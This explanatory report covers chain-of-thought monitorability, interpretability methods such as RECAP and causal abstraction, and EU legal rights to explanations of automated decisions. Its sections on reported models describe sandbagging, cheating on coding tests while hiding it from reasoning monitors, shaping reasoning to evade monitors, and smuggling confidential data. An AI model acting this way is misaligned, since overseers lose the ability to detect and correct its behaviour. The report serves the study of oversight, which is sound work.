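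The researchers suggest that information useful for reconstruction may displace information useful for auditing. Their descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, which left little room for both. A developer who keeps training until FVE stops rising may therefore end up with an auditing tool that is worse for some purposes than the one from 400 rounds earlier.

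## Keeping a model's reasoning readable during training

Researchers read a model's activations to try to recover information that the model never wrote down. Developers could avoid some of this work if the model wrote that information in its chain of thought, where anyone with access can read it. OpenAI already uses automated monitors to check chains of thought for misbehaviour.

A model may write clear reasoning because it can't do the task without it, much as most people need paper for long division. Or it may do so because graders rewarded reasoning that looked clear and blameless, in which case it might give the same answer without the text. An overseer can't tell these cases apart by reading, but the difference matters because a model can more easily leave out steps the grader dislikes when it doesn't need to write them down.

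### Why some reasoning has to be written down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and while it computes a token, layer 20 can't send anything back to layer 1. Information from layer 20 can reach layer 1 only through the text, when the model runs again after writing the token.

According to the necessity argument, if a task is too long for one pass through the network, some of the intermediate steps must appear in the text. Suppose a model has 32 layers and uses two of them for each step of a calculation, and each step depends on the one before. The model can complete 16 steps in one pass. A 40-step calculation takes three passes, so the model has to write down at least two intermediate results.

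The argument shows that information has to pass through the text, but not that people will understand it, since a model might use ordinary words to mean something else. So far this seems to be a minor problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests of the company's flagship model, reports no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

The argument also applies only to reasoning that takes many steps. Copying the answer from "Hint: B" takes hardly any calculation, so a model can follow the hint without writing about it. This may be one reason why reasoning models often fail to mention hints. Planning to steal a file and cover the tracks would probably take more reasoning, so a low rate of mentioning hints doesn't show that a model would leave such a plan out of its written reasoning.

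### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its readable reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures this rather than faithfulness. If a model leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, its reasoning doesn't describe the whole calculation, but a monitor that already knows that fact can still follow the rest. The reasoning is inadequate for monitoring only if it omits information the monitor needs or presents it in a form the monitor can't understand.

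OpenAI introduced its set of monitorability tests in December 2025. In each test, a model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question may be whether a planted hint influenced the answer, which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the output has some measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task. Researchers know the right answer and score the monitor by

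g-mean² = share of real cases it catches × share of innocent cases it clears

If the monitor catches 40 of 50 runs with cheating and clears 45 of 50 without, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none of the runs without cheating, and one that flags runs at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

Tests with hints need a further adjustment because a model may pick the hinted option even without the hint. If it picks that option in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% of runs with it, the hint accounts for (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 60% of the hinted answers given with the hint present. The monitor should not be expected to attribute the other 40% to the hint.

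Chance variation can also look like an effect. During one training run, the monitor's score fell on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Guan and colleagues found that the model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little to detect. The drop could have been mistaken for a sign that the model had begun to hide what it was doing. They now split the 30 samples from each condition, using 18 to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 12 to score the monitor. With this correction, the later part of the run has too few valid cases to score.

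*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score written reasoning on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The method needs few resources and works on existing transcripts, but a clear and complete argument for Saturn could score well on both measures even if the model wrote it because of the hint. Emmons and colleagues recommend using the scores alongside tests on models that are trying to evade monitoring.

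### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. As in the December 2025 study, models were generally easier to monitor when their reasoning was longer, and monitors given the reasoning did much better than those without it. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test of monitorability.

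Most of the gap arose because Astra often wrote little or nothing, leaving out the evidence the monitor needed. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, matched for length. It remained on two others, including one in which Astra answered health questions after reading a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them independently of that opinion.

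On the same test, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Earlier hint studies usually found the opposite pattern, in which the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. An overseer who reads only the reasoning or only the answer may therefore miss an influence that appears in the other.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this did not always reflect an improvement in the model. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them.

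Other tests measure how well a model can control its chain of thought when a user tells it to, for example by avoiding certain words. Poor control is reassuring because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request probably can't reshape it to mislead a monitor. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% in a study published in March 2026 by OpenAI and several universities. On chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

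In one example, Astra was asked which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything other than the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. It could write about anything because recalling a name doesn't require written steps.

OpenAI also instructed the models to sabotage a simulated copy of its systems without the monitors noticing. Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning substantially more often than Sol did. A monitor designed for the test also saw the models' actions and missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had built it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent category of alert in the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses.

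Astra could also deliberately underperform when instructed to, without alerting monitors built to detect this. Checking its actions helps less here, because a deliberately poor result looks much like an honest failure. Its reasoning would be the natural place to look for the difference, but Astra can now control what appears there.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The lower rate is a reason to expect less misbehaviour, but it doesn't make the remaining misbehaviour easier to find. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic and considers it very likely that this kind of monitoring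 will be unable to do its present job within a year.

### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The necessity argument covers only what a model can't do in a single pass, so it covers less as models improve. Suppose the 32-layer model learns to complete each step in one layer instead of two. It can then do 32 steps per pass, so the 40-step calculation requires one written result instead of two, and a 30-step calculation no longer requires any.

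Astra could do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning. Some of the tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so it couldn't have done the working in tool calls or in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI does not plan to offer a version with reasoning switched off, but a model that can do without written reasoning may also write less of it when there is no restriction.

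Developers can also extend the calculation on purpose. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. With four loops, the original 32-layer model could complete 64 steps without writing anything. Reasoning that passes through text is limited to much less information than activations can hold, but people can read it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas an activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, has space for about 65,000.

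Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers in Astra and that several safety experts were alarmed. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

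In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined the causes more broadly. Models could do more without written reasoning if they predicted text better after pre-training or had certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI treats these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

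Developers could avoid looped transformers, but they can hardly avoid making models better at predicting text, since that is the purpose of pre-training. So even at a company that wants to prevent the decline, part of it may be a by-product of making models more capable.

### When the reasoning itself earns a reward

If models write less informative reasoning as they improve, developers could train them to write more informative reasoning, either by rewarding a model for looking open or by penalising it when a monitor finds bad intentions in its chain of thought.

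Suppose that a coding task is too hard for a model to solve honestly more than 30% of the time, but that it can always pass the tests by cheating. Passing earns 1 point, and the developer deducts 1 point if the reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. The expected rewards are:

| What the model does | Points for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
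| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work gets more reward than open cheating, so the penalty may reduce cheating for a while. But cheating without revealing it in its reasoning gets the model the most reward, so once the model happens to do this, training makes it more common.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this kind of outcome in 2025. According to Dingeto's summary, training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought led it to hide its cheating instead of becoming honest. The penalised reasoning can disappear from the text while the behaviour persists. This leaves the developer worse off, because the monitor finds little to flag and the training looks like a success.

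The necessity argument implies some limit to this. If a model can't cheat without planning it in writing, it can't cheat silently, and honest work earns the most reward among the remaining options. But this protection is weakest for cheating that takes little thought, and it weakens further as models need less written reasoning.

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that help set the reward. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward depends on that reasoning. For instance, rewarding reasoning that sounds well behaved could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore gives up the chance to improve the reasoning directly in order to preserve it as evidence.

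Developers have found the policy hard to follow. An automated check revealed that OpenAI had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

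Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI's analysis suggests that limited exposure does not necessarily cause visible damage. It provides little evidence about the effects of a deliberate, sustained penalty for particular thoughts, which would reward the model for leaving them out. The accidents also matter to outsiders who rely on the policy, because even the developers did not know at the time that they had broken it.

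Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning when graders don't see it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that sound careful and blameless could change how the reasoning sounds too. Astra shows that monitorability can fall without direct grading. The model's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant grading pressure on that text. The company doesn't yet know why. It has found that the increase correlates with the ability to work without written reasoning, and it is quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause it.

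OpenAI is now looking into how to train for monitorability without rewarding concealment. It is also looking into monitoring activations and into confessions, which are separately rewarded reports of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not said what that limit is.

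### Training chosen facts to stay readable

Dingeto proposes to train for readability in the activations. Having found that the reconstruction of an activation depends on few of an NLA's specific claims, Dingeto leaves the NLA alone and changes the target model. The method is called RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches small linear predictors, known as heads, to one layer of the model. While the model learns to predict text, the heads learn to predict designated facts from its activations. Training minimises

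error in predicting text + w × error in predicting the designated facts,

where w sets how much the facts matter. Both the heads and the model adjust to reduce the total, so the model learns activations from which the heads can extract the facts.

The facts come from outside the model. In the tests on real text, they included whether each word on a list had appeared in the recent text. The error falls when the activation reveals the right answer, even if that answer is unwelcome, so RECAP, unlike a penalty on bad thoughts, does not reward the model for hiding it.

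Dingeto also tried two simpler methods. Training the model to produce activations close to their own reconstructions destroyed the facts, because anything the reconstructions left out gradually disappeared from the activations. Fixed probes failed because how the model represented the facts drifted during training. Within 1,500 steps, probes that had worked well did little better than chance. The information was still there, and a simple conversion between old and new activations restored the probes, but an overseer who didn't know about the drift would have relied on nearly random readings.

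Heads that train with the model adapt as it drifts. But the model could also learn a code that only they can read, so Dingeto measures success only with new probes that were not used in training. With 512 designated words, most of which were absent from any given text, the heads reduced their error by always answering "absent". Their training looked successful, but the new probes found nothing. Giving present and absent words equal weight solved the problem.

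### What RECAP costs and achieves

RECAP can make a model worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this by the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat. With 64 designated words, RECAP added 0.010 nats to the loss of Pythia-160M, the small model on which Dingeto had earlier found many false words in an NLA's descriptions. The model therefore gave the right token about 1% less probability on average (e^−0.010 ≈ 0.99). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true increase may be zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13–18% less probability, which is a serious decline.

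The table gives the results with 64 words. AUROC is again the chance of ranking a true item above a false one.

| Measure on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects designated words (AUROC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by a new NLA that are true | 6% | 44% |
| New probe tells the NLA's true claims from false ones (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, with false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |
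| Probe detects false claims about words never designated (AUROC) | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The probes benefit much more than the NLA. A linear probe can now read the designated words from the activations, but more than half of the words the NLA reports are still false. When Dingeto set the probe to find the same share of the words as the NLA, about 80% of the words the probe reported were correct. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. In the small models trained on template stories, by contrast, new NLAs described the designated facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

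An overseer would therefore do better to use the probe to check the NLA. The probe caught 93% of the NLA's false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. It also remained reliable when an adversary replaced true words in an explanation with false ones that hardly lowered the reconstruction score. Dingeto did not test attacks on the activations themselves.

The model became less readable when Dingeto continued training it without the heads. The probes' AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level of the ordinary model. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. Developers usually train a model in several stages, so they would have to keep using the heads throughout. RECAP also can't help an auditor who receives a finished model, since it works only by changing the weights.

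### Facts that nobody named, and facts that nobody uses

RECAP gave the probes no advantage on words that Dingeto had not designated, so someone has to decide in advance what an overseer will want to know and supply the correct answers during training. This is easy for the words in a text, which the overseer could read directly. It would be much harder for a model's suspicion that it is being tested or its intention to deceive, because a developer has no independent record of these to train the heads on. Labels from staged examples might work, but the model could then learn to mark whatever those examples have in common.

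The evidence is also limited to template stories and one model with 160 million parameters, mostly with a single run for each setting. Nobody has shown what downsides the method would have in a large model, or how many facts such a model could keep readable at once.

Even a fact that every probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. When Dingeto replaced activations at the monitored layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A model trained with RECAP could store one copy of a fact where the heads read it and calculate with another copy elsewhere. If something then altered the second copy, the probe would still show the original fact, and the overseer could not tell that the model was using something different.

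## What a legal duty to explain can obtain

Developers can test a model's explanation by editing prompts, reading activations or retraining the model. A person whose loan application a model rejected can do none of these things, but in the European Union she may be able to demand an explanation from the company that made the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means, whether it uses a language model or a simple scoring formula. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes.

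### A refusal over ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which could not explain the refusal.

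A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the formula, and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information about her own. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitles people to enough information to verify an explanation. The Vienna court reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply false information.

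The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. This settled an old dispute described in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). Scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the word appears only in its preamble. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

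The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. But the Court did not add a right to check the explanation. It answered the question about verification together with two others, and mentioned only the duty to explain. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, such as other customers' scores, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore receive an explanation that only the authority or court can verify.

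### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The decision need not be fully automated, so the article can cover a loan officer's refusal of an application because of a score. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

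At an earlier stage, Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. The applicant receives none of this directly.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Article 13 but not Article 86. The table shows each provision's status in October 2026 and which of four things it requires.

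| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must inform whom | Company using the data informs the person | Deployer informs the person | Provider informs the deployer |
| Applies from | Already applies | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Documentation of the system | No | No | Yes, as instructions for use |
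| Main factors in a decision | Yes, including which personal data counted | Yes, as its "main elements" | Only help with interpreting outputs |
| Procedure applied | Yes | The AI system's role in it | Only in general terms |
| Internal computation | No | No | No |

None of the three provisions requires anyone to reveal the internal computation. A complete record of a language model's computation would not meet the Court's requirement that an explanation be intelligible.

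It is also unclear how much Article 86 achieves at present. Under Article 113, it applies from August 2026, but the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so it owes no explanation. An applicant could reply that the Omnibus postponed specific parts of the Act, but not Article 86. The amended text does not resolve the disagreement. Even if the applicant is right, the bank may have to explain a system before its developer has to supply the information needed to explain it.

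Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if those systems' design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would also exempt a bank with an unchanged older scoring system from Article 86, even after 2027. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### One refusal and one reason

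In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) use a nightclub bouncer as an analogy for a company that explains its decisions. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them the problem is their shoes. Someone in white shoes can confirm only that her shoes are white and that she was turned away.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with €4,000 in savings applies for a loan. The bank's model refuses anyone over 60, and refuses younger applicants only if they have less than €1,000 in savings. The bank does not want to admit that it uses age, so it tells her that it requires savings of at least €5,000. Her savings are below that figure and the bank refused her, so the explanation fits everything she knows.

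Le Merrer and Trédan show that an explanation of this kind is always available. They divide an applicant's data into legitimate features, x_l, and features the company wants to hide, x_d. The real model, C, uses both to reach a decision y. The company then invents a second model, C′, that uses only the legitimate features and gives the same answer for this one applicant:

C(x_l, x_d) = y and C′(x_l) = y

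It announces the real model's decision but explains the invented model, C′. The explanation is true of C′, uses only facts about the applicant, and is consistent with the decision.

Such models are also easy to find. If the bank sorts savings into low, medium and high, there are eight possible rules based on savings alone, because each level can lead to approval or refusal. Four of them refuse an applicant with medium savings. The bank can choose the one that sounds most reasonable, such as the rule that refuses everyone with low or medium savings. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules agree with any given decision, however many legitimate features there are, because swapping approval and refusal throughout a rule that agrees produces one that disagrees.

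An applicant therefore cannot tell from one explanation whether the bank used her age. CK had grounds for suspicion only because Dun & Bradstreet's information conflicted with the refusal. An agency that took more care over a false explanation would have made it consistent with the refusal.

### Comparing several decisions

The woman could learn more from another applicant. If the bank lends to a 40-year-old with the same €4,000 in savings, it cannot really require €5,000. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but receive different decisions. They prove that at least one such pair exists whenever a model's decisions depend on a hidden feature, so testing every possible applicant would be certain to find one.

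To see how hard this would be in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated four features as ones that a bank might hide. For 50 customers not used in training, they replaced these features with those of other real customers and counted how often the prediction changed. If a share p of comparisons reveals a change, the number of independent comparisons needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one is

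n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Feature replaced | Predictions that changed | Comparisons for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | about 1,700 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 330 |
| Employment | 1.86% | about 245 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | about 200 |
| All four | 4.25% | about 106 |

The last column shows the formula's results for Le Merrer and Trédan's measured rates. They give 160 to 2,555 comparisons for a 99% chance, but those figures correspond to a 99.9% chance. By either calculation, one applicant could not do this alone, and the bank could block anyone who sent it hundreds of enquiries.

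Stronger discrimination is easier to detect. Suppose that the bank approves 60% of younger applicants, and that it would also approve any successful older applicant if she were younger. If older applicants have 80% of the younger group's approval rate, changing the age alters the decision in

0.60 × (1 − 0.80) = 12%

of comparisons, and about 36 comparisons are enough. If they have only 10% of that rate, the share is 54%, and six are enough. The 80% figure is a threshold that US employment regulators use as a sign of possible discrimination. A bank that discriminates only in borderline cases would be much harder to catch, and a failure to find an incoherent pair never proves that none exists.

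Real applicants also rarely match in every legitimate respect. The 40-year-old might have a better repayment record that the woman doesn't know about. To rule this out, she would need a complete list of the features the bank uses, which the bank may not provide. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users could pool their observations, as researchers did when they studied Uber's pricing with 43 accounts. The list of scores that the expert wanted from Dun & Bradstreet would similarly have let CK compare her result with many others without submitting any false applications.

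### What access to the model adds

A data protection authority can learn more than any applicant, because the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. If it obtained the bank's model, it could change the woman's age in her file from 62 to 40 and run the model again. It would not have to find a second applicant who otherwise matched her, and it could repeat the test for every customer. If the model were a simple scoring formula, the authority could also read how many points the formula deducts for age.

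But the model might infer age from other data, such as how long someone has worked. Changing the recorded age might then make no difference, even though the model treats older people worse. The authority also has to know that the model it receives is the one that made the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest cryptographic proofs like those that let cloud customers check a remote computation, though in 2019 they knew of no such method for explanations.

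Bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination have a more limited power under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 77, they can get documentation that companies keep under the Act if they ask the authority that supervises the market. They could learn from it which data a system uses and how its developer tested it, but not why the system refused a particular woman. Much of this documentation may not exist until the postponed duties apply.

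### Reasons that a person can dispute

A duty to explain can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the computation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their point of view and contest a decision. If the bank has overlooked one of the woman's accounts and tells her that her savings are too low, she can correct the mistake and ask a person to reconsider. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who describes this part of the GDPR as a version of "algorithmic due process", meaning an opportunity to be heard. It also reports that many scholars doubt how effective a right to explanation would be, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules.

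An explanation also commits the company to a position. Once the bank has told one customer that it requires €5,000, it risks contradicting itself whenever it lends to someone with less. If the woman shows that she has €6,000, the bank has to approve the loan or give another reason, and a sudden change of reason would give an authority grounds to investigate. A false explanation is therefore riskier for the bank than silence would be if the law allowed it.

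*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* goes further and argues that the law should require justification instead of a technical explanation. On this view, the bank must give good grounds for refusing the loan, and people can assess those grounds without knowing how the system reached its result. This works well if the dispute is about whether the woman can afford the repayments, but less well if she suspects discrimination. Her low savings might justify the refusal even if the bank overlooked low savings in younger applicants. Only comparing her with those applicants or testing the model would reveal the unequal treatment.

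Unlike the bouncer, who knows why he turned someone away, a bank that uses a language model may not know why the model recommended a refusal, and might honestly pass on the model's own explanation. If that explanation omits a decisive influence, as explanations in the hint experiments often did, the applicant receives a false account even though nobody lied. Penalties can deter a company from inventing reasons, but they don't give it a way to find out what its model did. The Court held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, so a bank that cannot find out how its language model reaches decisions has a legal reason to use a simpler model whose rules it can read.

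## Checking an explanation against the computation

A data protection authority can read a bank's scoring formula directly. If the bank uses a language model instead, the authority receives billions of numbers, perhaps with an explanation from the developer or an NLA. To find out whether the explanation is true, someone has to compare it with the calculation that the network performs. A sceptic can argue that no such comparison settles the matter:

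1. We can check an explanation of what a network computes only against the network itself.
2. The network consists of numbers, so to compare it with the explanation we need an interpretation, which links some of those numbers to the explanation's terms.
3. A wrong interpretation can make a false explanation look true, so we have to check the interpretation too.
4. By the first two premises, that check requires a further interpretation.

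Every check would then depend on an interpretation that nobody has checked. Suppose an NLA reports that a model has noticed a hint. We could look for the hint with a probe, but the probe may respond to something that usually accompanies hints. We could then patch the activation the probe reads. If the model's answer changes, we still have to determine whether we altered its record of the hint or something else stored in the same place.

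The second premise is too strong, because we can read a network's inputs and outputs without interpreting its activations. If an explanation implies that a certain change inside the network will turn the answer from B to A, we can make the change and look at the answer. The regress therefore ends at the network's behaviour. But networks that work differently inside can behave in the same way, so we need to know how much we can learn about the steps in between from a correct prediction about outputs.

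### Swapping values between runs

Many explanations describe an algorithm, a series of steps that each calculate a value from earlier ones. Causal abstraction is a way of defining when a network carries out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the general idea in an equation, which in simplified notation reads:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

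Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches that come with a prediction. They patch the activations that supposedly hold the value of one step from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is

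pairs of inputs for which the outputs match ÷ all pairs tested.

To make a swap, researchers have to decide which numbers hold the value. Networks often spread a value over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers. They swap one or more entries in the new list and convert it back with φ⁻¹. In a common method called distributed alignment search, they adjust φ until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The search selects a map that makes the explanation look true, so the map is the kind of interpretation that the sceptic worries about.

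### Two accounts of one small network

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Write a ⊕ b for the parity of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network that outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ could get there in different ways:

Account A: calculate p = x₁ ⊕ x₂, then output p ⊕ x₃.

Account B: calculate q = x₂ ⊕ x₃, then output x₁ ⊕ q.

Suppose we build a network with three hidden units, h₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₃, whose output is h₁ ⊕ h₃. Account A is correct by construction. The unit h₂ stores a copy of x₂ that the output never uses.

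Both accounts predict the right output for all eight inputs, so we can't tell them apart by running the network normally, but we can with interchange interventions. There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source inputs. If we treat h₁ as p and swap it, the network's output matches account A for all 64 pairs. If we instead treat any unit or group of units as q and swap it, the output matches the other account for only 32 pairs, which is no better than guessing.

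But the result changes if we allow an alignment map. Let the map rewrite the three units as

q = h₂ ⊕ h₃, u = h₁ ⊕ h₂, r = h₃.

The map is reversible, because we can recover h₃ from r, then h₂ from q and r, then h₁ from u and h₂. Here is one swap, with 1, 0, 0 as the base input and 0, 1, 0 as the source:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) for the base | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rewritten as (q, u, r) | 0, 1, 0 |
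| With q replaced by its value for the source | 1, 1, 0 |
| Converted back to (h₁, h₂, h₃) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Network's output, h₁ ⊕ h₃ | 0 |
| Account B's prediction, x₁ ⊕ q | 0 |

The output matches account B for this pair and the other 63, so account B now has an IIA of 100%. Yet the map calculates x₂ ⊕ x₃, and the network never does. The swap affects the output by changing h₁, which holds the value that account A describes.

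Fixing h₂ at 0 in every run exposes the trick. All eight outputs stay correct, and account A still scores 100%. Account B falls to 50%, because its map relied on a unit that doesn't affect the network's output.

Either account is enough to predict the output, but we need the right one to know what happens in the intermediate step. If x₂ and x₃ were facts about a loan applicant, a regulator who relied on account B would wrongly conclude that the network compares them with each other before considering anything else.

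### How many explanations pass

We know which explanation of the parity network is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests in networks that had learned a task by themselves. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the parity of two bits, then searched exhaustively for certain kinds of explanation.

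They first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task when the rest is removed. The error of a circuit is

1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree.

They found 85 circuits with no error. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They then started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that gave it an IIA of 100%. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

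These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two labellings count as different even if they differ on only one neuron, and some of the 159 mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons. More seriously, two different algorithms each passed the causal test perfectly.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of mappings with perfect IIA rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

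Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that models with many tasks have fewer possible explanations. But all these networks are tiny, and the same problem appeared in a somewhat larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that did their part of the task perfectly.

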